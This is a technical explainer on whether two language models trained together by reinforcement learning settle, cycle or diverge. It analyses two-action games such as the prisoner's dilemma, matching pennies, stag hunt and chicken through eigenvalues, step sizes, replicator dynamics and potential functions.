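# Stability of learning when two language models train together with shared and opposed incentives

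## What does it mean for two language models to train together stably?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict text and then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a scoring rule gives each output a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside the network) to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Usually nothing else changes during this process, but sometimes a model's score depends on what a second model does, and the second model is learning too. Examples include two negotiating agents, or a lead agent and its sub-agents. In the research system of *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), the lead agent sets the sub-agents' tasks and works from their reports, and training updates both roles from the same runs.

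Whether two language models train together stably depends on the learning rule, the incentives, and which quantity we expect to stay constant.

### One model, one update

A model's policy is the probability it gives each possible output in a given situation. The probability of a long answer is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) use the simplest case, where models play games by outputting a single token, "C" for cooperate or "D" for defect. If we ignore any other tokens the model might output, its policy in a given situation is described by one number, the probability p of cooperating.

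The reward a model receives for a joint outcome is its payoff, and training raises the payoff's expected value. Policy-gradient methods do this by sampling outputs and shifting probability towards the ones that scored well. "Well" needs a yardstick, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheap one, the group baseline. Its algorithm samples several outputs for the same question (64 in that work), takes their mean reward, and reinforces the outputs above the mean while making those below it less probable. Older methods trained a second network, often about as large as the model, to predict the reward. *Back to Basics* (2024) gives a particularly simple form of the update. For k sampled outputs y₁ … yₖ with rewards r₁ … rₖ,

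change in weights ∝ (1/k) Σᵢ (rᵢ − mean of the other rewards) × ∇ log π(yᵢ)

where π(yᵢ) is the probability that the policy assigns to output yᵢ, and ∇ log π(yᵢ) is the direction in which to move the weights to raise that probability fastest. *DeepSeekMath* uses the mean of the whole group, divides by the standard deviation of its rewards, and adds a reference penalty. This is a charge for moving away from the starting model, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

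The reward part of the update depends only on differences in reward within a group of outputs. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that if every output in a group earns the same reward, the group contributes nothing to this part of the update, however poor the outputs were. A lack of updates is therefore weak evidence that a model has found anything good.

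### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory studies situations in which each player's payoff depends on everyone's choices. Its best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players cooperates or defects, and the payoffs (first model's, then second model's) are:

| | Second model cooperates | Second model defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First model cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First model defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

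*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses these same numbers for ten-round games between language models. The order of the four payoffs makes the table a dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) labels them temptation (5), reward (3), punishment (1) and sucker (0). Defecting earns a player 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. So each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

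Let the first model cooperate with probability p and the second with probability q. The first model's expected payoff is

V(p, q) = 3pq + 0·p(1 − q) + 5(1 − p)q + 1·(1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 4q − pq

Training the first model changes only p. Raising p lowers its payoff by 1 + q per unit, which is between 1 and 2, while raising q would increase its payoff by 4 − p per unit, which is at least 3. Each model's payoff therefore depends more on the other's policy than on its own, but its own gradient contains no information about how to influence the other.

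A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither player can raise its expected payoff by changing only its own policy (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026, *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*). Since 1 + q is positive for every q, a player always raises its expected payoff by lowering p, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single-round game. When the game repeats indefinitely, policies can depend on earlier rounds. John Nash observed in comments on the first experiments that a threat to defect forever after one defection can then sustain cooperation as an equilibrium.

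A zero-sum game leaves no room for cooperation, because one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The standard small example is matching pennies, in which both players show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. The prisoner's dilemma is not zero-sum, because the two payoffs add up to 6, 5 or 2 depending on the outcome. Both players want to avoid the outcome that totals 2, but they have opposed interests in who gets the 5. Hao and colleagues call games with both shared and opposed interests mixed-motive, and they consider most realistic settings with several agents to be of this type.

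### What a second learner changes

Suppose both models start at p = q = ½, so that all four outcomes are equally likely. Let the first model's group consist of four games, one with each outcome, so that its rewards are 3, 0, 5 and 1, with a mean of 2.25. Relative to that mean, its two cooperations scored +0.75 and −2.25, a total of −1.5. Its two defections scored +2.75 and −1.25, a total of +1.5, so the update makes defection more likely.

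In a numerical example, the first model has a single weight a, with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), and starts at a = 0, where p = ½. With the group mean as baseline and a step size of 1, the update formula moves a to −0.375 and p falls to about 0.41. The second model makes the same calculation on its own rewards, and its probability also falls to about 0.41. If only one model had updated, its expected payoff would have risen from 2.25 to 2.39. Because both updated, each model's expected payoff falls to 2.06.

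When a single learner trains on a fixed task, its expected payoff depends only on its own weights. In joint training, a model's expected payoff and its gradient also depend on q, which changes at every step, so researchers call the problem non-stationary. A naive learner ignores this and updates as if the other player's policy were fixed. Ordinary training produces naive learners by default. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) extends the group baseline to two players in this way, with each policy following the gradient of its own payoff.

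In the prisoner's dilemma, the moving surface makes a naive learner misjudge how large its payoff will be, but not which direction improves it, since defection is always the better reply. Matching pennies is worse because the second learner can reverse the direction of the first learner's update. The player who wants a match should move towards heads while the other shows heads more than half the time, and towards tails once the other shows heads less than half the time.

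### Two models, or one model on both sides

In self-play, one set of weights plays both sides. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains language models this way on zero-sum games such as tic-tac-toe and a small form of poker. The prompt tells the model which role it has, and the algorithm keeps a separate baseline for each role because moving first may be an advantage. The problem is still non-stationary, since the opponent changes during training, but self-play limits which combinations of policies the pair can reach. If both sides of the prisoner's dilemma receive the same prompt, then p = q at every step, so one side can never reliably exploit the other, as could happen with two separate models. Prompts that name the role loosen this restriction, though an update for one role still changes how the model plays the other, because the roles share weights.

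The choice between shared and separate policies matters even when incentives don't conflict. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small teams of language models on mathematics and coding, with the same reward for every role. In some runs all roles shared one policy, and in others each type of role had its own. Under the shared policy, roles with short outputs contributed more than an equal share of the gradient, and the roles that wrote the solutions learned slowly. Separate policies learned faster and usually reached a higher peak. But where several copies of one role ran in parallel, that role's policy could drift after the peak, and its outputs became more random and less accurate. The team ran each of its 36 configurations only once, so the size of any single effect is uncertain. Still, the drift arose because the parallel role took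 one optimizer step per copy, and merging those steps delayed the decline, so an unstable run does not prove that incentives conflict.

Developers can also avoid the problem by training only one side. Zeng and colleagues report that the makers of Kimi K2.5, a language model that delegates work to sub-agents, froze the sub-agents, partly to prevent training instability. The lead agent then trains with sub-agents that stay the same, but they never adapt to it.

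### Where learning can lead

A single learner that climbs a fixed surface in small steps cannot cycle, because each step takes it higher. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018) stresses that this argument fails for two learners. Each follows the gradient of its own payoff, and there is generally no single surface that both climb, so their paths can be periodic or even chaotic.

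The simplest outcome is a fixed point, a pair of policies at which both updates are zero. It need not be a Nash equilibrium. Mazumdar and colleagues construct games in which learning converges to points where a player could still gain by changing alone, and other games with Nash equilibria that gradient learners almost surely avoid. The group baseline can also create what looks like a fixed point. If both models cooperate in every sampled game, all rewards equal 3 and neither model updates until one samples a defection and earns 5.

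Learning may instead run to an extreme, with some probability heading for 0 or 1, as p and q do in the single-round prisoner's dilemma. Or it may approach a limit cycle, a closed loop of behaviour that nearby learning paths approach and then repeat. Learning can also cycle without a limit cycle. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that a broad family of learning rules, run in continuous time on zero-sum games whose equilibrium mixes all the actions, repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to almost any starting point. These paths do not converge to a common loop, so where the pair circles depends on where it started. Finally, learning may be chaotic, which means that behaviour stays within bounds without ever repeating, and two training runs that begin almost identically drift apart until one is useless for predicting the other.

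### Four things that can be stable

"Stable" can refer to the weights, the behaviour, the behaviour averaged over time, or the payoffs, and any of these can look settled while another is still changing.

A model's weights can keep changing when its behaviour barely changes. In the one-weight model above, a keeps falling forever, more and more slowly, while p approaches 0. When a goes from −5 to −10, the weight doubles in size, but the chance of cooperating only falls from 0.7% to less than 0.005%, which nobody would notice in practice. For the same reason, researchers need to measure a large network's behaviour directly. Zeng and colleagues measure how much the token probabilities in a fixed set of responses change between nearby checkpoints (saved versions of the model), and they track accuracy separately.

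Behaviour can also keep changing while its average settles. In matching pennies, two learners may cycle for as long as training lasts, yet over many cycles each plays heads about half the time, which is the equilibrium policy. Many classical convergence results concern this average. They are of limited use for language models because a developer normally deploys one checkpoint, which may come from any point in the cycle. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) notes that neural networks are inherently hard to average over time, so deploying the average instead is not easy.

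Payoffs are the easiest quantity to plot and perhaps the most misleading. In zero-sum self-play, the two sides' rewards cancel in every game, so their total stays at zero whether the model is improving, cycling or getting worse. More refined payoff measures have a similar problem. A common one is regret, the gap between what a player earned on average and what its best single policy would have earned in hindsight. Mertikopoulos and colleagues point out that convergent, recurrent and chaotic systems can all have equally low regret.

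None of the four senses of stability implies a good result. Mutual defection in the single-round game is stable in behaviour, in average behaviour and in payoffs, and the weights barely move. If both models are moved to a 10% chance of cooperating, each still gains by defecting more, so training takes them back. Each earns 1, when mutual cooperation would give each 3. Garcia Segura and colleagues found that language models reached exactly that payoff of 1 when they trained two naive learners on the repeated game. Mutual cooperation pays more but is unstable in a single round, where the gain from defecting, 1 + q, is largest when the other model always cooperates. A pair that never settled but averaged 2 points each per game would be unstable in its behaviour, yet both models would earn twice as much as under mutual defection.

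## How can one tell whether two learners will settle, cycle or run away?

When each model has only two actions, the pair's policies are a point (p, q) in a square, and training moves that point. To predict where it ends up, we need to know which way it moves from each place and what happens near the places where it stops.

### The joint update field and its Jacobian

Let p and q be the probabilities that the first and second model take their first action, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected payoffs. The first model can only change p and the second can only change q, so naive learners move together in the direction

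F(p, q) = (∂V₁/∂p, ∂V₂/∂q)

This is the joint update field. Its first entry is what the first model gains by taking its first action instead of its second, given what the other model currently does. Write r₁₂ for the first model's payoff when it takes its first action and the other model takes its second, and so on. Then

∂V₁/∂p = uq + c, where u = (r₁₁ + r₂₂) − (r₁₂ + r₂₁) and c = r₁₂ − r₂₂

The number u is how much more attractive the first model's first action becomes when the second model goes from never taking its own first action to always taking it. The number u′ is the corresponding quantity for the second model.

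A rest point is a place where both entries of F are zero. To see what happens nearby, we take the Jacobian, the matrix of how each entry of F changes with p and with q:

| | Effect of raising p | Effect of raising q |
|---|---|---|
| **First model's gain** | 0 | u |
| **Second model's gain** | u′ | 0 |

The diagonal entries are zero because a model's expected payoff is linear in its own probability, so its gain doesn't depend on its own policy.

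A number λ is an eigenvalue of this matrix if multiplying some displacement from the rest point by the matrix scales that displacement by λ. With very small steps, the displacement changes as e^(λt), where t is the number of updates times the step size, so it shrinks if λ is negative and grows if λ is positive. If λ is complex, its real part gives the rate of shrinking or growth and its imaginary part gives the speed of rotation. When every eigenvalue has a negative real part, learners that start close enough to the rest point return to it exponentially fast. When some real parts are negative and others positive, the point is a saddle, which attracts along some directions and repels along others. Mazumdar and colleagues and *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) use the same test with the signs reversed, because their players minimise losses.

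For the matrix above, λ² = uu′. If uu′ is negative, both eigenvalues are purely imaginary, and two naive learners following this field circle the mixed rest point. If uu′ is positive, one eigenvalue is positive and the other is its negative, and the learners move away from the rest point from almost every nearby starting point. In both cases the eigenvalues add up to zero, so they can't both have negative real parts, and the rest point can't attract the learners from every direction.

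### Four games

| Game | First model's gain | Second model's gain | Rest point inside the square | Eigenvalues | Result with very small steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −1 − q | −1 − p | none | – | both defect |
| Matching pennies | 4q − 2 | 2 − 4p | (½, ½) | ±4i | circling |
| Stag hunt | 2q − 1 | 2p − 1 | (½, ½) | ±2 | matching actions |
| Chicken | 1 − 2q | 1 − 2p | (½, ½) | ±2 | opposite actions |

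In the prisoner's dilemma, the gain from cooperating is never zero inside the square, so there is no rest point there to which the eigenvalue test can be applied, and both models' probabilities of cooperating fall to 0. Garcia Segura and colleagues had their language models play a version where the temptation payoff is 4 instead of 5. That makes u = 0, so in a single round the gain from cooperating is −1 whatever the other model does.

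In matching pennies, suppose the first model wins when the pennies match, and the winner of each round receives 1 and the loser −1. The eigenvalues, ±4i, have zero real part, so the pair circles the rest point (½, ½) at a constant distance. Letcher and colleagues trace this to a conservation law like that of energy in physics. The conserved quantity here is the squared distance from the rest point, which stays constant because the field is always at right angles to the line from the rest point to the pair's current position.

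In the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt the stag. A hunter who goes for a hare gets 3 if the other hunts the stag and 1 if both hunt hares, while a lone stag hunter gets 0. The eigenvalue +2 belongs to the direction in which p and q rise or fall together, and −2 to the direction in which one rises as the other falls. Differences between the two models therefore shrink, while any shared preference for stag or hare grows. Both end up hunting the stag if p + q starts above 1, and hares if it starts below 1.

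In chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Both get 3 if both swerve, and both get 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, the one who goes straight gets 4 and the other gets 1. The eigenvalues are the same as in the stag hunt, but their directions are swapped, so any lean the models share dies out, while differences between them grow. Whichever model starts out less likely to swerve ends up always going straight.

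In chicken, self-play therefore behaves differently from separate training. Self-play with identical prompts keeps p = q, so the pair can't move in the only direction that leads away from the mixed point. The policy settles at swerving half the time, and each side earns 2 on average. Two separate models would end up with one earning 4 and the other 1, an average of 2.5. In the stag hunt, the direction that leads away from the mixed point lies along p = q, so self-play still leaves that point.

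Garcia Segura and colleagues trained pairs of language models on repeated versions of both games, and the results fit these predictions. With the stag-hunt payoffs above, nine runs out of ten ended with both models hunting hares. In chicken, with a crash worth −5 and mutual swerving worth 2, all ten runs ended with one model swerving and the other going straight. A further chicken experiment shows how much the starting point matters. The team gave one model a summary of earlier rounds, and the untrained models already tended towards the outcome that favoured that model. It came out ahead in 80% of runs. When the team changed the letters that stood for the other model's actions, the initial tendency reversed, and the model with the summary got the worse outcome every time, despite its extra information.

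### Cycling policies, settled payoffs

The signs of u and u′ and the position of the rest point are enough to classify every two-action game. In *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, which first appeared in 2000, Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013) did this for exact gradients and infinitely small steps. They proved that the two policies either converge to a Nash equilibrium or keep moving while each player's average payoff converges to its payoff at a Nash equilibrium.

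The proof takes three cases:

- If u or u′ is zero, at least one player's gain is constant. That player goes to an extreme, which makes the other's gain constant too, and the pair converges to a point on the edge of the square.
- If uu′ is positive, as in the stag hunt and chicken, the paths run away from the rest point until they reach an edge, and the pair converges to a Nash equilibrium there. (The exception is a start exactly on the saddle's attracting line.)
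- If uu′ is negative, the paths are ellipses around the rest point. When that point lies outside the square or on its edge, the pair still converges. Only when it lies inside do the policies cycle.

A zero-sum game has u′ = −u, which rules out the second case. If both players receive the same payoff, u′ = u, which rules out the third.

In the cycling case, the average payoff over a full loop equals the payoff at the rest point (p\*, q\*). On an ellipse, p equals p\* plus a multiple of a cosine, and q equals q\* plus a multiple of a sine. The expected payoff contains only a constant and terms in p, q and pq, and the cosine, the sine and their product all average to zero over a full loop. If an ellipse is too large for the square, a pair on it hits an edge and slides along that edge. After one or more such contacts, the pair joins the largest ellipse that fits inside the square, which in matching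 pennies is the circle of radius ½.

The theorem guarantees only convergence to Nash payoffs, which may be low or not unique. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash payoff is 1 each, so convergence means mutual defection. In the stag hunt, the payoff could be 4 or 1.

### What finite steps change

Real training takes steps of a definite size η. One update then multiplies a small displacement along an eigenvector by 1 + ηλ, so the condition for settling is that |1 + ηλ| is below 1 for every eigenvalue. For matching pennies with η = 0.1,

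|1 + 0.1 × 4i| = √(1 + 0.16) ≈ 1.077

The pair now spirals outward instead of circling at a constant distance from equilibrium. The distance grows by a factor of 1.077 per update and doubles in about nine updates. It grows because each update moves the pair along a tangent to its current circle, which takes it outside that circle.

Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't stop it. At η = 0.1, a full loop takes about 16 updates, and the distance from the centre more than triples. At η = 0.01, a loop takes about 157 updates, and the distance grows by 13%. Singh and colleagues' theorem extends to finite steps only if the steps keep shrinking on a suitable schedule.

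Multiplying all the payoffs by four has the same effect on the dynamics as multiplying the step size by four, since only their product enters the formula. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through the same kind of game with payoffs xy and −xy, for which the eigenvalues are ±i instead of ±4i. With η = 0.1, the growth factor is only 1.005, and the distance goes from 1.41 to 3.83 in two hundred updates.

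The outward spiral can't continue forever, because probabilities can't leave the square. In *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2019) analysed a form of gradient learning that adds up all past payoffs and converts the totals into probabilities. They proved that in any two-action zero-sum game whose only equilibrium is fully mixed, and with any fixed step size, at least one player plays a single action with certainty at every update after some point. The average policies still converge to the equilibrium. But each loop takes longer than the one before, so T updates contain only about √T loops. Late in such a run, both policies can stay unchanged for a long time before one of them flips, and a developer who stops watching during that time would wrongly think that training had converged.

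Something similar may have happened with language models. Garcia Segura and colleagues found that models trained on matching pennies at their usual learning rate ended up playing deterministic strategies. When the researchers cut the learning rate by a factor of ten, the models oscillated around the mixed equilibrium with average payoffs near zero, as we would expect from the step-size calculation. This isn't a clean test, though, because the researchers also reduced the weight on one part of the training loss.

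The calculation so far assumes that both models update at once. If they take turns, with the second responding to the first's new policy, the pair in matching pennies cycles without spiralling outwards for any step size below ½, as long as it stays away from the edges. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) studies this version.

Finite steps can also destabilise a rest point that attracts learners in the small-step limit. Suppose the eigenvalues are −a ± bi with a positive. The condition |1 + ηλ| < 1 then becomes

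η < 2a / (a² + b²)

With eigenvalues −1 ± 4i, the learners settle if the step size is below about 0.118. With −0.1 ± 4i, the limit falls to about 0.0125. Strong rotation with weak attraction therefore requires very small steps, which Letcher and colleagues list as one of the main practical problems with gradient methods in games. For this reason, some methods are designed to damp the rotation instead of shrinking the step.

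Step size matters much less at a saddle. In the stag hunt with η = 0.1, each update multiplies a shared lean by 1.2 and a difference between the models by 0.8, so the pair still moves away from the saddle. Very large steps can change this behavior. Bailey and Piliouras note that fixed steps can provably produce chaos even in some two-action coordination games.

### The replicator dynamic

So far the models have adjusted their probabilities directly, and real models don't do this. They adjust weights, and the weights determine the probabilities. The best-studied way of accounting for something like this comes from evolutionary biology. In the replicator dynamic, an action's probability grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the current average. With two actions, the average payoff is p times the payoff of the first plus 1 − p times the payoff of the second, and a line of algebra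 gives

dp/dt = p(1 − p) × (gain from the first action)

This is the joint update field from before, with each entry rescaled. The factor p(1 − p) is ¼ at p = ½ and falls to 0 at p = 0 and p = 1, so learning slows near those two values.

The equation also describes some learning rules exactly in the limit of small steps. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of cross-learning, in which a player who takes an action and receives a payoff between 0 and 1 moves its policy towards that action in proportion to the payoff. If the player has two actions and takes the first with probability p, taking it raises p in proportion to 1 − p, while taking the second, which happens with probability 1 − p, lowers p in proportion to p. The expected change in p is therefore p(1 − p) times the difference between the two actions' payoffs.

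Ordinary policy-gradient training slows down even more near the extremes. In the one-weight model with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), the gradient for the weight a contains a factor of p(1 − p), and converting the change in a into a change in p multiplies by the same factor again. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) derives this squared factor, p²(1 − p)², for the prisoner's dilemma. It also proves that a population of such learners converges to pure defection if the rule for pairing them ignores how they behave.

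The squared factor greatly affects speed. If both models in our prisoner's dilemma cooperate 1% of the time, reducing this to 0.1% takes about 2.3 units of training time under the replicator dynamic and about 900 under the policy gradient. Recovery under the policy gradient is just as slow if incentives change. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) ran a policy-gradient learner as the matcher against an opponent that played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time of the switch, the learner's probability of playing tails was so low that it adapted slowly. When they added a third action that forfeited the round, the learner's regret grew in proportion to the length of the game.

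Rescaling doesn't change the result of the eigenvalue test at a mixed rest point. Both factors are positive there, so uu′ keeps its sign and only the speeds change. In matching pennies, the eigenvalues ±4i become ±i under the replicator dynamic and ±i/4 under the one-weight policy gradient. Rescaling also preserves the averages in two-action games. Dividing either rescaled equation by its factor leaves the gain, which is therefore the rate of change of a quantity that depends only on p. A full loop returns p to its starting value, so the gain averages to zero over the loop, and q must average to its equilibrium value. With three or more actions, this argument fails for the policy gradient. Hennes and colleagues show that in a biased version of rock-paper-scissors, the replicator dynamic's average policy converges to the Nash equilibrium but the policy gradient's does not.

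Under the replicator dynamic, we can also apply the test at the corners of the square, where both models are deterministic. Each eigenvalue at a corner equals what one of the models would gain by switching its action. At mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, switching lowers a model's payoff from 1 to 0, so both eigenvalues are −1 and the corner attracts. At mutual cooperation, switching raises the payoff from 3 to 5, so both eigenvalues are +2 and the corner repels. The corners where the models choose the same action attract in the stag hunt, and those where they choose different actions attract in chicken. In matching pennies, the loser at any corner would gain 2 by switching, so no corner attracts.

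### Where a local test falls short

An eigenvalue with a zero real part doesn't determine whether the learners settle, cycle or run away. In matching pennies, a tiny change to the learning rule can turn the circles into an inward or outward spiral, as finite steps do. Under the one-weight policy gradient, both eigenvalues at mutual defection are zero because the squared factor flattens the field there. The pair still converges, but showing this requires a calculation beyond the Jacobian.

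Nor does an attracting rest point have to be a Nash equilibrium. Consider two players who each control one number and have the payoffs

V₁ = ½x² + 2xy and V₂ = −y² − 2xy

The field is (x + 2y, −2x − 2y). Its eigenvalues at (0, 0) are about −0.5 ± 1.3i, so learning spirals into that point. But if y stays at 0, the first player's payoff is ½x², so x = 0 is its worst choice and moving in either direction would raise its payoff. Learning still settles there because the second player's responses reverse the first player's moves. This can't happen in a two-action game with probabilities as the variables, because payoffs are linear in each player's own probability, but they need not be linear in neural network weights.

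The test also doesn't tell us which of several attracting outcomes the pair will reach. To predict that, we need to know the boundary between their basins of attraction (the sets of starting points that lead to each outcome) and roughly how noisy the learning is. Garrido-Merchán considers a stag hunt in which hunting hares always pays 3, hunting the stag together pays each player 4, and hunting it alone pays 1. The mixed rest point is then at a ⅔ probability of hunting the stag instead of ½, so the models need more initial trust to reach the better outcome. Under a learning rule that keeps making occasional mistakes, with a moderate noise level, the pair spends 85% of its time with both hunting hares and 12% with both hunting the stag. As the noise shrinks towards zero, the share for hares approaches 100%, even though both players would earn more by hunting the stag together.

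Finding that a rest point repels learners doesn't show where they go next. In a two-action game they can only end up at an edge or on a cycle around the rest point, and Singh and colleagues' theorem covers both cases. *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (2019) shows that the theorem does not carry over to games in which the players jointly steer a system that follows linear equations and each tries to minimize a quadratic loss. In two of these games, players who started close to a Nash equilibrium and took steps of size 0.05 moved away from it and converged to limit cycles. Their average payoffs did not necessarily approach the Nash payoffs. In the experiments, policy gradient could fail to reach a Nash equilibrium in up to a quarter of such games.

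## What happens when interests are partly shared and partly opposed?

The signs of u and u′ classify two-action games, but they don't measure how much the two models' interests are shared and how much they are opposed. We can separate any two-player game exactly into a shared part and an opposed part.

### Splitting the payoffs

Let A be the first model's payoff for a joint outcome and B the second model's. Then

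(A, B) = ((A + B)/2, (A + B)/2) + ((A − B)/2, (B − A)/2)

The first term is a common-interest game, in which both models receive the same payoff. The second is a zero-sum game. Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, build a theory of arbitration on this split. Only one such split exists, because the sum of the two payoffs fixes the common part and their difference fixes the zero-sum part. For the prisoner's dilemma it gives:

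| Outcome | Payoffs | Common-interest part | Zero-sum part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Only the first cooperates | 0, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| Only the second cooperates | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the common-interest part, a model gains 0.5 by cooperating if the other cooperates and 1.5 if the other defects. In the zero-sum part, it gains 2.5 by defecting, whatever the other does. The gain from defecting is larger in both cases, so a model does better overall by defecting.

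Kalai and Kalai solve the two parts separately. They add the best payoff in the common-interest part to what each player can guarantee itself in the zero-sum part, which here gives 3 + 0 = 3 each. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011) works through a less symmetric game:

| | Second player's action 1 | Second player's action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **First player's action 1** | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
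| **First player's action 2** | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

The best common payoff is 340 each, and the first player can guarantee itself 100 in the zero-sum part, so the solution is 440 and 240. To reach it, the players choose the outcome worth 600 and 80, and the first pays the second 160. Two naive learners would end up with only 300 and 100, because the first player always earns more from action 2 and the second player's best reply is also action 2. They can't make agreements or side payments. Each follows the gradient of its whole payoff, so we need to know what happens when the shared and opposed parts act at once.

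### A model with shared interest, opposed interest and damping

Suppose each model controls a single number, x for the first and y for the second, and their payoffs are

V₁ = −½ax² + (s + k)xy

V₂ = −½ay² + (s − k)xy

The number a is the damping. It measures how strongly each model's own payoff pulls its number back to 0, as a reference penalty roughly does near the starting model. The number s measures the part of the interaction that benefits both models alike, and k the part in which one gains what the other loses. The joint update field is

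F(x, y) = (−ax + (s + k)y, (s − k)x − ay)

and its Jacobian has the rows (−a, s + k) and (s − k, −a). The eigenvalues at the rest point (0, 0) are therefore

λ = −a ± √(s² − k²)

Two-action games fit this model with a = 0. The interaction numbers from the previous section are then u = s + k and u′ = s − k, so matching pennies has s = 0 and k = 4, and the stag hunt has s = 2 and k = 0.

When s and k are both positive, the outcome depends on which is larger. If k is larger, the two interaction terms have opposite signs. Training pushes x toward the sign of y, but pushes y toward the opposite sign to x. This makes the pair rotate, and damping turns the rotation into an inward spiral. If s is larger, training pushes both numbers toward the same sign. Each model's move strengthens the other's incentive to move the same way, and the pair heads for an extreme unless the damping exceeds √(s² − k²).

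With a = 0.1, s = 1 and k = 2, the eigenvalues are about −0.1 ± 1.73i. The pair spirals in if the step size is below

2a / (a² + k² − s²) = 0.2 / 3.01 ≈ 0.066

Even at the best step size, about 0.033, the pair takes about 417 updates to halve its distance to the rest point and makes almost four full loops in that time. Swapping the two numbers, so that s = 2 and k = 1, changes the eigenvalues to about 1.63 and −1.83, and the pair then moves away from the rest point. At a step size of 0.05, its distance along the growing direction doubles about every nine updates. Smaller steps slow this growth but don't stop it.

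More shared interest can therefore stabilize learning at first and then destabilize it. With a = 0.1 and k = 2, raising s from 0 slows the rotation, so the largest safe step rises from 0.05 at s = 0 to 0.5 at s = 1.9. But once s passes about 2.0025, the rest point repels the learners at any step size.

This model is an illustration, and equal damping is one of its main simplifications. Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games*, treat the general case of two players with one number each. Its eigenvalues are

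λ = m ± √(h² + p² − z²)

where m is the average of the Jacobian's two diagonal entries, h is half the difference between them, p is the shared interaction and z is the rotation. In our model, m = −a, h = 0, p = s, and z has the size of k. The rest point attracts when m is negative and m² + z² is greater than h² + p². So rotation helps learners settle in the small-step limit, while shared interaction and unequal damping make settling harder.

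With equal damping, every attracting rest point is a local Nash equilibrium. This can fail with unequal damping. In the earlier example, the rotation was strong enough to hold the pair at the first player's worst choice even though h was 1.5.

Unequal learning rates matter less in this small setting. Chasnov and colleagues show that if learning that starts near a local Nash equilibrium converges to it at one ratio of learning rates, it does so at every ratio, provided the steps are small. This isn't true in general for players with many parameters, but Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020) show in a companion paper that it is true for such players in zero-sum games.

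### Why the single-round prisoner's dilemma can't cycle

In a potential game, a single function φ changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches its action. We can easily check whether a two-action game has such a function by going around the four outcomes, letting one player switch at a time, and adding up the switching player's gains. If φ exists, the total must be zero, because φ returns to its starting value.

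In the prisoner's dilemma, starting from mutual cooperation, the first model gains 2 by defecting, and the second then gains 1 by defecting too. The first loses 1 by returning to cooperation, and the second then loses 2 by doing the same. These four changes sum to zero, so the game has a potential, which is 0 for mutual cooperation, 2 when only one model defects, and 3 for mutual defection. In matching pennies, whichever model is losing gains 2 by switching, so the gains from four switches sum to 8 and no potential exists.

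In general the total has size 2k. A symmetric game has the same payoff table from either side, so u = u′ and k = 0. Every symmetric two-action game is therefore a potential game:

| Game | φ when both take the first action | φ when they differ | φ when both take the second action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (cooperate, defect) | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Stag hunt (stag, hare) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Chicken (swerve, straight) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

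For mixed policies, we average φ over the four outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma this gives φ(p, q) = 3 − p − q − pq, and its slopes, −1 − q and −1 − p, are the two models' gains from cooperating. If the models change their probabilities at rates c₁ and c₂ times those slopes, then away from the edges of the square

dφ/dt = c₁(∂φ/∂p)² + c₂(∂φ/∂q)²

This is never negative when c₁ and c₂ are positive, and it is zero only at a rest point. A pair would have to bring φ back down to return to an earlier position, so smooth gradient learning can't cycle in these games. The argument also holds if the models have different learning rates, and it covers the replicator dynamic and the one-weight policy gradient, since they only multiply each slope by a positive factor. It can fail in some games when large steps overshoot, but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where the gain from cooperating is negative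 everywhere.

The potential also helps explain why noisy learners favoured hares in Garrido-Merchán's stag hunt. In that game φ is 0 when both hunt the stag and 1 when both hunt hares, so the learners favoured the higher peak of φ.

In the prisoner's dilemma, outcomes with a higher φ have a lower total payoff. The simultaneous update from the first section raised φ from 1.75 to 2.02 while lowering both models' expected payoffs.

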